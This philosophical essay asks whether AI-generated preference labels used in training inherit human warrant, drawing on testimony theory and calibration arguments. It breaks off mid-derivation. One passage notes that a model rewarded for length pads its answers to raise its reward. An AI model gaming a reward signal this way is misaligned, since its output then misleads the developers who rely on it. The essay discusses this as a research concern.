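The opening premise relies on the idea that a speaker transmits warrant only if the hearer has it because the speaker had it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* illustrates this with a USB cable, which transmits information when the second device has it because the first device had it and the cable connects them. If an annotator and an AI labeler both have good grounds for choosing A, the annotator has not necessarily transmitted warrant to the labeler, because the labeler's grounds might not depend on hers.

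No person has judged the pair for nearly all AI labels, but people may still have had warrant for the verdict, because they sometimes settle a comparison without seeing it. For example, many people have written that Cyril Ramaphosa succeeded Jacob Zuma as president of South Africa. Knowing this leaves little to judge between an answer that names Zuma and one that names Ramaphosa. The claim that warrant requires having judged the pair is therefore false for some labels. It is much more plausible for the loan pair, where no published fact comes so close to deciding between the answers.

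### Relaying a verdict and extending a practice

Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, describe a father, Rupert, who has laryngitis and a broken internet connection, so he writes down questions for his eight-year-old son Ian to ask the provider by telephone. Ian repeats the provider's answers without understanding them, and Rupert fixes the connection. Ian never knew how to fix it, but a defender of necessity can easily reply that he was working like an answering machine and that the testimony came from the provider.

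A court clerk who copies a judge's verdict into a register is in the same position. Anyone who reads the entry can rely on the judge as long as the judge had good grounds and the clerk copied correctly, whether or not the clerk has a view of the case. An AI labeler that rejects "Jacob Zuma" does nearly the same thing, since it mostly repeats what people had already established. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2025) distinguishes reflective understanding of why something is true from reliable transmission of truths, and argues that language models lack the first but can reliably pass on information that others have already justified. The clerk's copying would count as reliable transmission.

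Suppose an apprentice wool grader has watched her master grade several hundred fleeces and now grades one he never saw. She has no verdict to copy, so any mistake she makes is in applying what she learned, whereas the clerk's mistake would be a copying error. An AI labeler that picks A for the loan pair is in her position, because it applies a practice learned from human examples to a new case. So is an annotator doing what Coyne calls extension, although the annotator is at least a person who has read both answers.

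The apprentice's master had no warrant for any judgment about this fleece. But if he had graded at random all those years, a buyer would lose most of the reason to trust her. Her grade therefore has plenty of human warrant.

A defender of transmission can correctly reply that the master taught her a skill and testified to nothing about the new fleece. But the argument against AI labels still fails, because its opening premise is false as it stands whether or not teaching transmits warrant. If it does, a source need not have had warrant for the same judgment. If it doesn't, human warrant can arrive without transmission.

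The premise owes much of its appeal to the common assumption that a hearer comes to know exactly what the speaker stated. The philosopher Joey Pollock calls this idea, that successful testimony preserves content, the dominant view, and argues that its simple version faces a dilemma even for ordinary exchanges between people. Nobody upstream of the AI labeler ever stated that A is better than B, so any human warrant that reaches that label must come through other judgments that bear on it.

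### A teacher who rejects her own lesson

Two well-known cases help show what the people earlier in the chain must have had. In Lackey's Creationist Teacher, which Carter and Nickel quote in full, Stella teaches fourth grade and believes in creationism as a matter of faith. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and thinks a teacher should present what the evidence best supports. She uses reliable library sources to prepare her lesson and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and now seem to know it, although Stella doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it.

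If this is right, then necessity is false in its original form. Paul Faulkner replies that the principle needs a better formulation, because the biologists knew and their knowledge reached the children through someone who lacked it. On the revised principle, a hearer gains knowledge by testimony only if somebody earlier in the chain had it. This concession removes one quick objection to AI labels, since a labeler need not believe or know anything to pass on what other people know.

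Sebastian Kletzl defends transmission differently. He takes Stella's statement to be short for "according to the authorities, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*", which she does know. A label on the South African pair could be short for something similar. This doesn't work for the loan pair, because the annotators said nothing about it that the labeler could report.

Audi responds with a dilemma. If the children rely on Stella's word alone, they don't know, because she would have taught whatever the school required, true or false. If they have reason to think the school requires only truths, they do know, but partly on the basis of that reason. Graham has answered that almost nothing children learn in class would then count as testimonial knowledge.

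The dilemma has more force against an AI labeler. A labeler given the principle "prefer the friendliest response" will apply it as readily as one about candor, so the developer needs some reason to think the instructions are good. He may well have one, having written them. In that case, part of the label's warrant is still human, but it comes from the developer's judgment rather than the annotators'.

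### A fossil that nobody had classified

In Creationist Teacher, Stella told her class something that somebody already knew. Peter Graham devised a case called Fossil in which nobody knew it beforehand. In the version in *Testimonial Knowledge* (Graham 2016), a devout creationist must teach evolutionary theory at a public school. She doesn't believe the theory, but she is conscientious, and by reading widely she becomes nearly an expert on fossils. On a field trip she finds a fossil which proves that ancient humans once lived in the area, a surprising new discovery. She tells her pupils, and they believe her. Because she has mastered the theory and is committed to teaching it properly, she would not easily have said this if it were false.

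Graham concludes that the children know ancient humans lived there. If so, they are the first people to know it. Faulkner's reply doesn't help, because there was no earlier knower whose knowledge the teacher could have passed on.

The AI labeler is in a similar position to the teacher. The labels and other human writing it learned from correspond to her textbooks, and the loan pair corresponds to her fossil. The AI may have no beliefs about loans or friendship, just as the teacher lacks the beliefs about the age of the earth that her lesson requires. The developer who accepts its label is in the children's position.

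The parallel is imperfect. Graham stipulates that the teacher would not easily be wrong, whereas a developer has to find out how often the labeler is wrong. The teacher can cite a worked-out theory, but there is no comparable theory of how to ask a friend for 200 euros. Most importantly, whether ancient humans lived in a place doesn't depend on what palaeontologists would say about it. Part of the loan question is also independent of what people would say, since A's plan either would or wouldn't recover the money. But how much awkwardness is worth risking for 200 euros is not. If experienced, sensible people would split 60 to 40 over the pair, their practice doesn't settle which one an apprentice should choose, and a confident choice of A would go beyond what they could have taught.

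Carter and Nickel think another weakness of Fossil is that the teacher is not a practicing scientist and doesn't follow valid scientific methods. In the case they propose, Grant Scholars, three leading physicists share a religious belief that conflicts with the existence of a certain particle. One observes the particle and submits the result to *Nature*. The other two referee the paper, repeat the experiment and confirm the result, and Stella then teaches the result to her physics class. The class learns that the particle exists, although neither Stella nor any of the three physicists believes it.

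The class's warrant seems to come from the experiments and the checking, not from anyone's belief. That is somewhat encouraging for AI labels, but the referees repeated the work, and nobody repeats an AI labeler's judgment unless the developer arranges it.

### Burge and Wright on the missing knowledge

Burge accepts that the children in Fossil learn something that no single person upstream knew. In a 2013 postscript to his original paper, he argues that the knowledge was still there, spread along the chain. Palaeontologists knew what such fossils show, and the teacher could interpret this one because of what they knew. Burge compares this to long mathematical proofs and scientific explanations, which a group can know even though no member grasps the whole.

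Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic. A scientific instrument that gives its readings in plain words can provide its users with knowledge, though nobody insists that the instrument knows what it reports, and they see no reason to require more of people. An AI labeler looks a lot like such an instrument, so if their objection holds, its labels could have warrant whether or not its sources had knowledge. Still, Burge's account could be right about a particular labeler even if it is wrong as a rule for all testimony.

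For the loan pair, the dispersed knowledge might include the facts that people often miss hints about money and that a named date makes repayment easier to discuss. Many people know such things, and some have written about them. But knowledge of the pair itself may be missing. The teacher in Fossil has seen the fossil, whereas in RLAIF a chatbot wrote answer B and a model processed it, so possibly nobody knows that B recommends dropping a hint. Strictly speaking, then, the human knowledge in the chain falls just short of supporting the label. A person could supply the missing knowledge by reading the two answers, without deciding which is better.

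Stephen Wright gives a different account of what the teacher passes on. In *The Nature of Testimonial Justification*, Wright (2014) points out that a person can have justification for a claim without believing it. Someone who sees that the street is wet but forms no belief about it has "propositional" justification. Once she believes it because of what she saw, her justification is "doxastic". On his account, the teacher in Fossil has propositional justification for what she says, and her pupils acquire it. Since they also believe her, they can know something that she doesn't. *The transmission of knowledge and justification* (Wright 2016) develops this into a general account in which the transmission of knowledge depends on the transmission of justification.

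Wright argues that justification has value even when it goes unused, against the objection that it is then worthless. In his example, a man ignores good evidence that his wife is having an affair, then believes it because a fortune-teller says so. The evidence doesn't support the man's belief, but he is still better placed than someone with no evidence, because he could form a justified belief by relying on what he saw. Graham and Bachman explain that Wright's account also requires the speaker to base her statement on her justification. The teacher does this, because she says what the fossil shows rather than what she personally believes.

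Wright's account is harder to apply to an AI labeler for two reasons. First, having propositional justification means being in a position to form a justified belief, and it is disputed whether a model can form beliefs at all. Second, Wright argued in *In Defence of Transmission* (2015) that transmission happens only if the listener presumes that the speaker has justification. A reward model can't presume anything about the labels it fits, but the developer can. The developer therefore has to be the listener, and should have some grounds for presuming that the labeler has justification.

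### What the labeler must have learned

Both replies require that the labeler has acquired whatever gave the human judgments in its history their warrant, and that its label results from this. The presence of human judgments in that history is not enough.

Two labelers might both pick A, as the human annotator did, for different reasons. The first has learned from human writing and earlier labels that a clear, friendly request tends to spare both friends embarrassment, and it picks A because A proposes such a request. The second has learned that annotators usually chose the shorter answer, and it picks A because A is shorter. The writing that trained the second labeler may contain just as much wisdom about loans, but that wisdom doesn't influence its choice. This labeler is like the man with the fortune-teller, who had the evidence but believed the right thing for another reason. On Wright's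 account, the second labeler passes on no justification for A. Burge could say that the relevant knowledge exists in the chain, but not that the label depends on it.

A developer can test for the difference by changing the pair. If he adds pleasantries to A but leaves its advice alone, the second labeler may switch to B, while the first should stay with A. If he adds that the friend has just lost her job, many tactful people would shift toward B, and a labeler that had learned their practice should too. Such tests can't prove what any single label is based on, but a labeler that fails them has probably learned something other than tact.

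Even an AI labeler that learns faithfully from human annotators can pass on only the warrant their judgments had. If the annotators preferred answer A because it was quicker to read, a labeler that favors short answers has learned their practice correctly, but their judgments gave little support to A in the first place.

### New information and old

Greco distinguishes two roles of testimony, and the distinction helps to decide how much checking a label needs. Testimony can bring information into what he calls an epistemic community, or distribute information the community already has. Such a community is a group, such as a research team, a company or a family, whose members cooperate on tasks that depend on information. The standards for acquiring information should be stricter, because they are meant to keep bad information out, whereas distribution should be easy. Greco compares this to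 a military base, which is harder to enter than to move around in.

Greco reserves the word "transmission" for distribution. A speaker transmits knowledge to a hearer if the speaker knows the thing, the hearer believes it on her word, and both meet the standards for distribution. An accountant who tells a client that the tax rules have changed does this. A job applicant who says that she has relevant experience does not, even if she knows that she has it, because the interviewer has to check before the company relies on it. Testimony of this second kind can still generate knowledge in a hearer who meets the stricter standards, and Greco allows that this can sometimes happen even when the speaker herself doesn't know.

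A label that repeats an established fact, such as who succeeded Zuma, distributes information the community already has, but a label on the loan pair introduces a new judgment, however much old knowledge went into it. By Greco's standards, the developer should treat the labeler like the applicant and check its own work, even if its human sources are good. New human annotators need the same check. OpenAI checked the contractors for InstructGPT before relying on them, partly by comparing their choices with the researchers' own. That check doesn't cover an AI labeler that later learns from the contractors' labels, because it tested how the contractors judged answers, and the labeler may judge them differently.

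## The generation view, and whether a model testifies at all

If a developer has to check a labeler's own work no matter how good its sources were, perhaps only the work matters. Jennifer Lackey, who devised the Creationist Teacher case, holds a similar view of testimony in general. She defends the generation view, on which a hearer can gain knowledge or warrant that the speaker lacked. In *Testimonial knowledge and transmission* (1999), she argued against both the thesis that every speaker in a chain must know what she passes on and the weaker thesis that at least the first speaker must. She then developed an alternative in *Learning from Words* (2008).

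Lackey's statement view holds that hearers learn from what speakers state rather than from what they believe. Zimmerman (2008), in a review of *Learning from Words*, explains that on this account a speaker is a source of knowledge because her statements are reliable, whether or not her beliefs are. Her statement should also be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false, and sensitive, meaning that she would not have made it if it had been false. Faulkner (2009), in another review, distinguishes Lackey's speaker condition, that the statement is reliable, from her audience condition, that the hearer must have positive reasons for accepting it.

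### Speakers who lack the knowledge themselves

In Lackey's case Persistent Believer, which Graham and Bachman reproduce, a neurosurgeon falsely tells Millicent, whose eyesight is normal, that his implants have disrupted it. She has good reason to accept this and does, but she goes on believing what she sees. She is then the only person to see a badger in a field. She later mentions it to her friend Bradley, who has good reason to trust her and knows nothing about the implants. Lackey concludes that Bradley knows there was a badger, although Millicent doesn't. The surgeon's statement is a defeater for Millicent's belief, but Bradley has never heard it.

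A defender of transmission can reply that Bradley's support did come from Millicent, since she had everything knowledge requires except freedom from the defeater. Graham and Bachman think this may work if the transmission view requires only that the materials of knowledge exist somewhere in the chain. Faulkner answers a similar case, Serious Student, with a dilemma. In that case Bartholomew, convinced by skeptical arguments that he is a brain in a vat, tells Audrey the way to a café. If his doubts disappear outside the classroom, he knows the way. If they persist, his directions are a guess from his own point of view, and Audrey can learn from them only if she has independent reason to think him reliable. The dilemma is weaker against Millicent's case, because she believes there is a badger and isn't guessing.

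An AI labeler could resemble Millicent. Asked about the two answers on the 200 euros, it might write that a language model cannot really judge friendships, and then pick A. If its choices are reliable, the disclaimer doesn't make them less so. But a developer who reads the disclaimer, unlike Bradley, now has the defeater too. He can cancel it by checking how often the labeler is right.

He might also ask where the disclaimer came from. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced models' denials of consciousness through their training. The standard wording was almost absent from the huge body of text the models first learned from, but common in the small set of example dialogues developers used afterwards. A disclaimer about friendships could have a similar origin, which would make it better evidence of what the developers wanted the model to write than of how well the model labels.

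In Lackey's other main case, Consistent Liar, Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her lie about the wild animals she has seen. A surgeon who can't repair it adds a second lesion that makes her misperceive animals in a fixed pattern. Her lies exactly reverse these errors. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and, intending to deceive, says she saw a deer. Henry believes her. Lackey thinks he learns that there was a deer nearby, because Bertha's statements are reliable even though her beliefs are false and her intentions bad.

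Faulkner grants that Henry could learn about deer from Bertha, but only by treating her "as a thermometer". In central cases of testimony, people tell others what they believe, and Bertha is in no position to do that. He adds that a counterexample to an established view must leave no room for reinterpretation. However, Graham and Bachman acknowledge that a looser transmission view fits Bertha's case less well than Millicent's. Millicent had good evidence of a badger, whereas Bertha's experience pointed to a horse.

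Preference labels make Bertha's condition easy to reproduce, because there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose a labeler picks the worse answer in 80% of pairs and a short script reverses every choice. The labels that reach the reward model are then right 80% of the time, and it would be odd to refuse them because the labeler was usually wrong. However, the labels are reliable because someone noticed the pattern of errors and wrote the script, just as the surgeon fitted one lesion to the other. The output can be trusted because of what these two people knew about such cases, even though neither judged the particular deer or pair of answers.

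### A warranted label without a believer

On the statement view, an AI label can have warrant even though the model that produced it believes nothing, provided the label is reliable and the developer has positive reasons for accepting it. This is compatible with the argument that no human warrant can reach a label because nobody upstream judged the pair, since the label's warrant need not have come from anyone upstream. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, cites Lackey's position as a reason why theories of testimony might extend to machines, since Lackey requires reliable testimony but not a testifier who knows.

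Lackey herself does not extend it that far. Freiman (2024) points out in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that Lackey takes testimonial beliefs to come from persons, who have intentions, desires and motives. This restriction is hard to justify from the statement view alone. If Bertha's beliefs and intentions contribute to what Henry learns only by making her statements reliable, it is unclear why he should learn less from an equally reliable source that has no beliefs or intentions.

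Zimmerman objects that speakers' minds matter more than Lackey allows. Speakers who conscientiously state truths they don't believe are rare, while liars, flatterers and schemers are common, so a sensible listener cares what a speaker thinks. This is a good point about evidence, and it applies to models too. What a labeler responds to when it picks A helps predict what it will pick next, so a developer has reason to investigate how the labeler works even if warrant depends only on its output.

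Reliability also has to be judged against a standard, which is clear for the badger and the deer. For the loan pair, the standard depends on which of Coyne's jobs the label is meant to do, and the statement view doesn't determine which. A labeler that reliably picks what the designers would pick may be a poor guide to what the public prefers.

### Whether the warrant is human

The statement view is a problem for anyone who hoped that AI labels would inherit warrant from people. A label could be reliable for reasons that owe little to human judgment. For example, a model might work out from first principles which advice tends to recover debts. The developer would then have warrant for the label, but not human warrant.

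One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the label would have changed if the human judgments the labeler learned from had been different, while the two answers and the facts about friends and money stayed the same. If advice writers and annotators had all held that naming a repayment date insults a friend, a labeler that learned tact from them would pick B. But a labeler that checks products with a program would still pick 56 for 7 × 8, even if annotators had preferred 54.

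A developer can run part of this test by training a copy of the labeler on reversed preference labels and seeing which verdicts change, but he can't easily do the same for the billions of words in its pretraining text. Where the wording is distinctive, an easier substitute is to trace it to the stage of training that introduced it, as Šekrst did. Choices between A and B are harder to trace this way.

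A label can also have human warrant even if changing people's opinions would not change it. The labeler may have learned from people that vague hints fail, but could also have worked this out from descriptions of how borrowers behave. If people's opinions changed, it would still choose A, but with less support for that choice. A negative result therefore shows that the labeler could have reached the same label without human judgments, but those judgments may still support it.

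The labeler depends on judgments that people made before its training ended, so its labels can become outdated. If the public comes to regard direct requests for money as rude, newly hired annotators will start to pick B, but the labeler will keep picking A until someone retrains it or changes its instructions. Its label will still depend on what people once judged, but it will be much weaker evidence of what people prefer now.

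A positive result can also mislead, because people can influence a label without giving it any support. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models in general. It argues that a model inherits the products of human testimony but not the standing of a testifier, and that this inheritance supports the model's output only if "target-sensitive correction" survives training. In ordinary life, people who have looked at the thing itself correct others who are wrong about it. An AI labeler might absorb the style and habits of advice without the corrections that kept the advice sound, and then what people wrote would have shaped its labels without making them any more likely to be right.

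### Labels that would have been the same anyway

A developer can fail to gain knowledge from a correct label even when the source of the label has that knowledge. Graham and Bachman quote a case by Fred Dretske about George, who can always recognize a Médoc and knows that it is a Bordeaux. George can also recognize a Chianti, but he thinks it is a Bordeaux too, because he believes Tuscany is in southern Bordeaux. After drinking a Médoc, he tells a friend that he had a Bordeaux. He knows this, but he would have said the same thing if he had drunk a Chianti. Dretske concludes that the friend can't learn from George's word that the wine was a Bordeaux.

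In Lackey's Almost a Liar, the cause is a motive rather than a mistake. Jill has seen an orca and tells Phil so, but she wants to promote a whale-watching business and would have reported an orca anyway. In Stephen Wright's variant, the speaker knows the truth but states it only because it suits her that the listener believes it. Graham and Bachman point out an important difference between the two cases, which is that only Lackey's speaker speaks from her knowledge.

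Suppose a labeler that favors long answers compares two more replies to the user who lent the money. Answer C is one line that recommends asking for it back. Answer D is much longer, with a draft message, a proposed date and a suggestion for what to do if the friend can't pay yet. D is better, and the labeler picks it. But the labeler would also have picked D if it had been filled with sympathy and advice about dropping hints, as its choice of B over the shorter A in the original pair shows. Its choice of D is correct, but the developer who relies on it is in the same position as George's friend.

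Like George, this labeler might recognize thorough advice but also mistake padding for thoroughness. Like Jill, it might weigh the advice properly but have a preference for length that would have decided the matter anyway. Or, like Wright's speaker, it might respond only to length. These labelers could agree on every pair in which one answer is much longer, but they differ when the answers are equally long. The labeler like Jill then judges well, the one like George still mistakes padding for thoroughness, and the one that responds only to length has no basis for choosing.

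The labeler's overall accuracy can conceal all of this. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs. A labeler that always picks the longer one is then right 70% of the time, but for any pair in which D is the longer answer,

P(D is better | D is longer and the labeler picks D) = P(D is better | D is longer) = 0.7

A developer who has counted the words therefore learns nothing more from the label. The 70% figure is also not the only defensible measure of the labeler's reliability, which is 100% on pairs where the longer answer is better and 0% on the rest. Zimmerman raises this difficulty against Lackey, who needs a way to decide which method or class of statements has to be reliable. For a developer, the relevant class is the pairs on which he will use the labels, and training changes that class. A model rewarded for length writes longer answers, often by padding them. Once the longer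 answer is better only half the time, the labels are no better than chance, even though the labeler hasn't changed.

The length labeler also shows why the test for human warrant isn't enough on its own. If annotators had usually chosen short answers, the labeler would have learned to favor those, so its labels depend on what people judged. But they don't depend on which advice is better, and that needs a separate test. Combining the two tests gives four kinds of labeler.

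| | Label would change if people had judged otherwise | Label would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Label would change if the other answer were better** | Has learned tact from people: human warrant | Checks products with a program: warrant, but not human warrant |
| **Label would stay the same** | Has learned from people's choices to favor length: human influence without warrant | Always picks the first answer because of a software fault: neither |

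A developer can sometimes make up for what the labeler lacks. In a case by Peter Graham, Susan sees a librarian, Judy, knock over a statue. Susan has never heard of Judy's twin, Trudy, who is working nearby and might easily have done it, so she doesn't know that it was Judy. But Bill, who can tell the twins apart and was looking at Trudy when he heard the crash, learns from Susan that it was Judy. A developer who gives a labeler like Jill only pairs of equal length is in Bill's position, because he has ruled out the mistake that the labeler can't.

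Someone else's vigilance can help in a similar way. Graham and Bachman describe a case by Sanford Goldberg in which Mary glances at a milk carton in Frank's fridge and tells her son there is milk. Frank usually empties the carton and puts it back, so Mary is right by luck. But Frank is in the kitchen and would have spoken up if the carton had been empty, and Goldberg argues that the boy therefore learns that there is milk. Similarly, if a person reads every pair and overrules the bad labels, the labels she leaves alone gain human support. This takes about as much work as having her label the pairs. A reviewer who looks at one pair in fifty gives much less support to the other forty-nine, since a bad label among them would normally have gone uncorrected.

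### Testimony or a reliable sign

Robert Audi and Elizabeth Fricker deny that cases like Bertha's refute the transmission view. As Graham and Bachman present their reply, a hearer who has found that someone's statements match reality can use them as a sign, as one might predict the weather from an animal's behavior. What the speaker knows is then irrelevant, but the hearer is drawing an inference from her words rather than taking her word for something. The transmission view applies only when a hearer takes a speaker's word.

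Lackey and Graham answer that many hearers have no such evidence and simply believe what they hear. Suppose two people have identical thoughts, but one is listening to a speaker who knows and the other to Bertha. If the first is relying on the speaker, so is the second, because changing the speaker doesn't change what goes on in the listener's mind. This seems right about Henry, but it is much less persuasive about a developer who uses an AI labeler. Like someone who has watched the animal and the weather for years, the developer normally has, or should have, a record to rely on, in his case figures on how often the labeler agrees with people.

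Fricker and Faulkner also argue that relying on a speaker means believing that she knows, so if she doesn't, the hearer's belief rests on a falsehood and isn't knowledge. The general idea behind this is counter-closure, the principle that nobody can know a conclusion by inference without knowing the premises. Matteo Baggio examines such principles as an alleged obstacle to gaining knowledge from AI systems that have none themselves. These principles have well-known counterexamples. In one from Ted Warfield, a speaker counts 53 people in a room that contains 52 and concludes that her 100 handouts will be enough. She knows that they will, although her count was wrong. A developer can also avoid the problem altogether by accepting the choice of A because of the labeler's record, rather than because he thinks the labeler understands friendship, which may be false.

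Faulkner suspects that Lackey's own theory turns testimony into a sign. Her theory requires that a statement be reliable and that the hearer have good reasons to think so. Learning from an instrument requires the same two things, so he calls her position a sophisticated version of the view that testimony is just evidence like any other. If he is right, the statement view puts the human annotator on the same level as the AI labeler, as a source whose output the developer has reason to think reliable, rather than making the labeler a witness.

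### Who answers for the label

Other philosophers hold the assurance view, on which a speaker who asserts something guarantees its truth to her listener, which no sign can do. Goldberg quotes Richard Moran's version, in which speakers publicly confer epistemic value on their words by presenting them as assertions. An annotator who tells a colleague that A is better has given her word, and he can fairly complain if she never read B. An AI labeler that puts 0.6 on A gives no such guarantee, so on this view its label isn't testimony, however accurate it is. But a guarantee doesn't make a careless annotator right, so the assurance view explains why we may blame her better than it explains why we should train on her labels.

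Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw a stronger conclusion from similar premises. They start from the widespread opinion that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. They add the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something is an act that commits the speaker to defending the claim with reasons. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but isn't about to flee, hasn't grasped what that commits her to. They conclude that if machines can't be responsible, they can't take on such commitments and so can't assert anything, which makes their outputs worthless as evidence unless a human vouches for the machine.

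Brandom's example is a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. He allows that one can infer from the squawk that something red is present, but he regards the parrot as a measuring instrument, like a photocell, and not as an observer. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks. Their conclusion is less drastic than it first appears, because someone who has watched the parrot for a month has a reason to believe that something in the room is red, and the squawk is part of that reason. The lack of a responsible speaker means only that the listener must answer for the inference.

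The developer, or someone the developer relies on, must therefore answer for an AI label. Sparrow and Flenady do not require this person to understand the machine's workings completely. It may be enough that she has seen it work reliably over time and that her peers have reason to trust her judgment. However, she can never hand over the responsibility. If the choice of A turns out to be bad advice, "the model picked it" may excuse her, but it doesn't justify the label. When a company credits the public with a principle and the model with applying it, no one is left to answer for the label.

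Freiman agrees that machines have no intentions, that nobody can hold them responsible, and that they aren't proper objects of trust. But he is dissatisfied with having no word for what people learn from them, so he proposes "AI-testimony". A person gains knowledge of a claim by AI-testimony if the claim is true, the AI's output states or implies it, an algorithm generated and delivered that output with no other human directly involved, and the person perceives the output much as she would perceive human testimony. Freiman assigns responsibility to the many people and institutions behind the system.

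Most AI preference labels don't meet this definition. The labeler's output is often just a pair of probabilities that one program passes to another, so nobody perceives it at all, let alone as they would a colleague's opinion. A verdict with written reasons would qualify if an engineer read it. The definition is also too broad, because Freiman's wording doesn't require the output to be reliable. Under it, an engineer who read the length labeler's verdict in favor of D would gain knowledge simply because the verdict was true and looked like something a person might write.

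Iizuka focuses on the recipient rather than the machine. Someone who takes an output at face value regards the source as a testifier, while someone who interprets it first regards the source as an instrument. A researcher can treat the same label either way. Recording "A is better" because the labeler picked A treats the labeler as a testifier. Running the pair in both orders and averaging the scores to cancel the labeler's position bias treats it as an instrument.

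Iizuka also calculates how much a recipient can add by filtering. If a source is right with probability *a*, and the recipient correctly tells true outputs from false ones with probability *b*, then the probability that an output he accepts is true is

ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.9, the result is about 0.93. Most of this comes from the recipient, since a source that was right only half the time would still give him 0.9. When he can't tell good labels from bad ones, *b* is 0.5 and the result falls to 0.6. A reward model that fits every label it receives doesn't filter them, so the labels it learns from are only as reliable as the labeler. If a person filters them by reading both answers, most of the resulting warrant comes from her.

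Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new definitions help us decide when to rely on AI. He recommends treating an AI as if it were a human testifier when considering a particular question, the way scientists use models, and dropping the comparison where a known difference between the two would affect the answer. For instance, a layperson choosing between two human experts looks at their records, their biases and whether other experts agree. Bell thinks these are also a good guide to choosing between two AI systems, because they bear on whether an expert is likely to be right.

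A developer choosing between two labelers can follow this advice, but he can't use it to determine whether their warrant is human. That depends on what the labelers learned from and how, and Bell lists training data and reinforcement learning from human feedback among the features of AI that have no counterpart in human testifiers. He also can't use the advice to determine who is responsible for a label, because the model lacks the property that would settle the question.

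### The label as an instrument reading

An AI label that nobody reads is better compared to an instrument's reading than to testimony. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) borrows Miranda Fricker's distinction between an informant, whose sincerity and competence a listener can question, and a mere source such as a thermometer. People check a thermometer for calibration rather than honesty. If an AI label is a reading, the developer no longer needs to ask whether the labeler understands friendship, but does need to find out how the labels relate to what they are meant to measure.

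Iizuka takes the conditions for relying on an instrument from Ernest Sosa. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as a record of good results or the word of someone who knows. These are close to Lackey's two conditions for testimony, and the similarity supports Faulkner's suspicion about her theory. Freiman and Boaz Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so none would count as reliable. Iizuka replies that people don't take readings so literally. Someone who sees a clock at 1:55:06 believes it is about 1:55, and the clock is accurate enough for that.

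Preference labels can be interpreted the same way. Suppose that when the labeler puts about 0.6 on one answer, people choose that answer 75% of the time. The developer should then read 0.6 as 0.75. If people choose it only half the time, he should read 0.6 as no information, however good the labeler's written reasons sound. The warrant applies primarily to readings of a certain kind, and to the loan label only because it is one of them. If he learns something that sets the pair apart, such as that B is much longer than A, he needs to know how often people choose the labeler's favored answer in pairs like that.

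A calibration holds only under the conditions in which it was done. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that a single figure for a chatbot's reliability makes little sense, because its accuracy varies with the topic and the wording of the prompt, and the company may alter the system between conversations. An AI labeler is more promising to calibrate, since the developer can fix the version, the instructions and the kind of comparison. But changing any of these creates a new instrument, and the old figures are at best a guess about its reliability.

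Calibration can restore human warrant, even for a labeler that learned nothing from people. Such a labeler might work out for itself how to compare pieces of advice, and the developer might trust it because it matched careful annotators on a thousand pairs. If people had judged otherwise, the labeler would still have picked A, so by the earlier test its label does not depend on them. But it would have failed the comparison with the annotators, and the developer would have had no reason to accept its choice. The test therefore has to cover the calibration check as well as the label. If the annotators clicked at random, their agreement with the labeler is no evidence that it is reliable, and the developer loses his warrant even though the labeler is no worse. If he calibrated it against another model's labels, the same question arises about that model.

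## How warrant fades or grows along a chain

Most AI labels come at the end of a chain in which people judged some pairs, a model learned from their choices, and other models learned from that model. A developer who calibrates one model against another lengthens the chain without learning how sound the original human judgments were. Philosophers and clergymen studied the same problem long ago, because most of what people believed about history and religion had reached them through many intermediaries.

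### Copies of copies

In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, John Locke approved of a rule of English law that accepted an attested copy of a record as good proof, but not a copy of that copy, however credible the witnesses. Locke thought the same held for testimony in general. A credible man who reports what he knows gives good proof, someone who repeats his report gives weaker proof, and someone who repeats the repetition gives weaker proof still. People misquote each other out of passion, self-interest, carelessness or misunderstanding.

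Locke argued against trusting an opinion more because it was old and often repeated. If hundreds of writers cite a single witness, one after another, they add nothing to his testimony. He concluded that "no probability can rise higher than its first original". If an AI labeler's preference for A went back to one careless click, training further models on its labels would add no evidence that A is better.

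In *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume observed that our knowledge of Julius Caesar has passed through countless mouths, manuscripts and editions. If every step weakens the evidence, all ancient history should eventually become impossible to believe. Yet Hume was sure that nobody would doubt Caesar's existence as long as printing continued. He answered this difficulty by arguing that the steps are all of one kind. Each depends on the fidelity of printers and copyists, so a reader who accepts one step accepts the rest without hesitation.

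This explains why people still believe in Caesar better than it explains why they should. A 1% risk of error at each of a thousand steps adds up to a large risk, even if the steps are identical. Hume granted that if each step were merely probable, the evidence would eventually disappear.

In 1699 the clergyman George Hooper calculated how much certainty is lost as a report passes from one person to the next, in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*. If a reporter gives a man five-sixths of full certainty that he will receive 1,200 pounds, the news is worth 1,000 pounds to him. If he hears it from a second reporter, who heard it from the first, his certainty falls to five-sixths of five-sixths, or about 0.69. Hooper also tried 100/106 per reporter, because money then earned 6% interest. At that rate about half the certainty is left after twelve reporters, just as a payment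 due in twelve years is worth about half its amount today.

If each reporter is 100/101 credible, a report loses half its credibility after passing through 70 of them. Hooper thought a written copy might be that reliable and last a century, so a text would still have half its credibility after 7,000 years. This is a better defense of our belief about Caesar than Hume's, because it relies on how rarely copyists make serious mistakes.

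Warrant grows, by contrast, when independent witnesses agree. Hooper reasoned that if two witnesses each give five-sixths of certainty, the second supplies five-sixths of the missing sixth, so together they give 35/36, and three such witnesses give 215/216.

### Labels with only two values

When Hooper multiplies his fractions, he assumes that once a report is wrong, it stays wrong. But a preference label has only two possible values, so a second error can undo the first. If one model changes an A to a B and the next changes it back, the last label matches the original by luck.

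Suppose that each link preserves a label with probability p, errs equally often in both directions, and errs independently of the other links. Let m_k be the probability that the label after k links matches the first one. After one more link it matches in two cases: it matched before and the link preserved it, or it did not match and the link reversed it. So

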